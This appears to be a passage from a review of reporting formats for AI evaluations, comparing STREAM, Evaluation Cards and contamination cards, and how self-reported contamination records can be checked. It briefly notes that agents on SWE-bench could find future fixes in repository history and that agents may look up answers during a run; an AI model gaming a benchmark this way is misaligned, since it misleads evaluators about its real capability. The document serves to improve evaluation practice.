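*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for developers' reports on tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It covers elicitation in more detail than the newer form. For full credit, a developer must describe the prompts, tools, sampling settings and limits on computation, and report margins of error and the number of runs. STREAM has no criterion on contamination. Angulo and colleagues suggest that authors who have completed a STREAM report refer to it instead of repeating the details.

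Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or an example question. An easier setup can hide a real difference between models. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when the test's creators required them to identify every correct answer.

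STREAM's request for an example question conflicts slightly with keeping tests private. Reed and colleagues think publishing one question preserves most of the protection. That is reasonable for a large test, but one question would be 3% of the private 33-question test in the Claude report, unless the developer wrote an extra question for publication.

Researchers have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand, so *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to collect published results and combine them with information about the models and benchmarks. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the sampling temperature. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one organization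 had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. Readers can report errors on the live site, citing a source, and the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, keeps a record of corrections.

Evaluation Cards list contamination among the things an evaluator settles before running a test. Angulo and colleagues object that nobody can know beforehand whether an agent will look up answers. Automatic collection also cannot extract a precaution that no author wrote down. The two formats could work together, with authors supplying the contamination record and software gathering it.

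The third format, the Contamination Transparency Card, comes from Nourbakhsh and colleagues' 2026 review of 55 studies. As Angulo and colleagues describe it, the card sorts overlap into exact copies, copies with surface changes to the text, items with the same meaning, and similar tasks. The first three count as direct contamination in the newer form, and the fourth as distributional. The card has no category for derivative, temporal or acquired contamination, because none of these requires overlap with the test item.

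| Format | What it documents | What it records about contamination |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in a model report | Nothing specific |
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores, with data on the model and benchmark | Checks made before the test |
| Contamination Transparency Card | A benchmark at its release | Four kinds of overlap with training data |
| Angulo and colleagues' form | One reported score | Five types, including lookups during the run |

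### Can readers trust a self-reported record?

The validator can detect a missing explanation but not a false one, so an author can write "controlled" five times without having done anything. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a form people fill in as a ritual would be worse than no form, because readers might assume it protects against contamination.

Authors may fill in these records carelessly. Many gave careless or contradictory answers on the compulsory checklist for NLP conferences, and this form would add a record for every score. A developer with 50 test results might well paste the same entries into all of them. Authors also have a reason not to be candid, since a paper marked "not controlled" may look worse than a rival with no disclosure.

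In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit empty answers by asking for specific facts, such as the graders' qualifications, instead of general assurances. The contamination form asks for specific facts in part. An author who claims to have controlled acquired contamination should state whether the network was off, who or what reviewed the transcripts, and how the evaluator monitored the boundary. A false answer would then be a definite misstatement, which is riskier for an author than a vague claim that the team "took steps to avoid contamination".

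Outsiders can also check some entries. If an evaluator publishes the transcripts, anyone can search them for visits to pages containing the answers. Users of SWE-bench did a similar search after learning that agents could find future fixes in a repository's history. They could see which results this had affected because the benchmark's leaderboard stores transcripts of submitted runs.

When transcripts are confidential, an independent body could inspect them and vouch for the entry. STREAM already lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its report if it shows them to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement. The same arrangement could cover entries about direct contamination. It would take far more work than filling in a form, so it is realistic only for scores that support important decisions.
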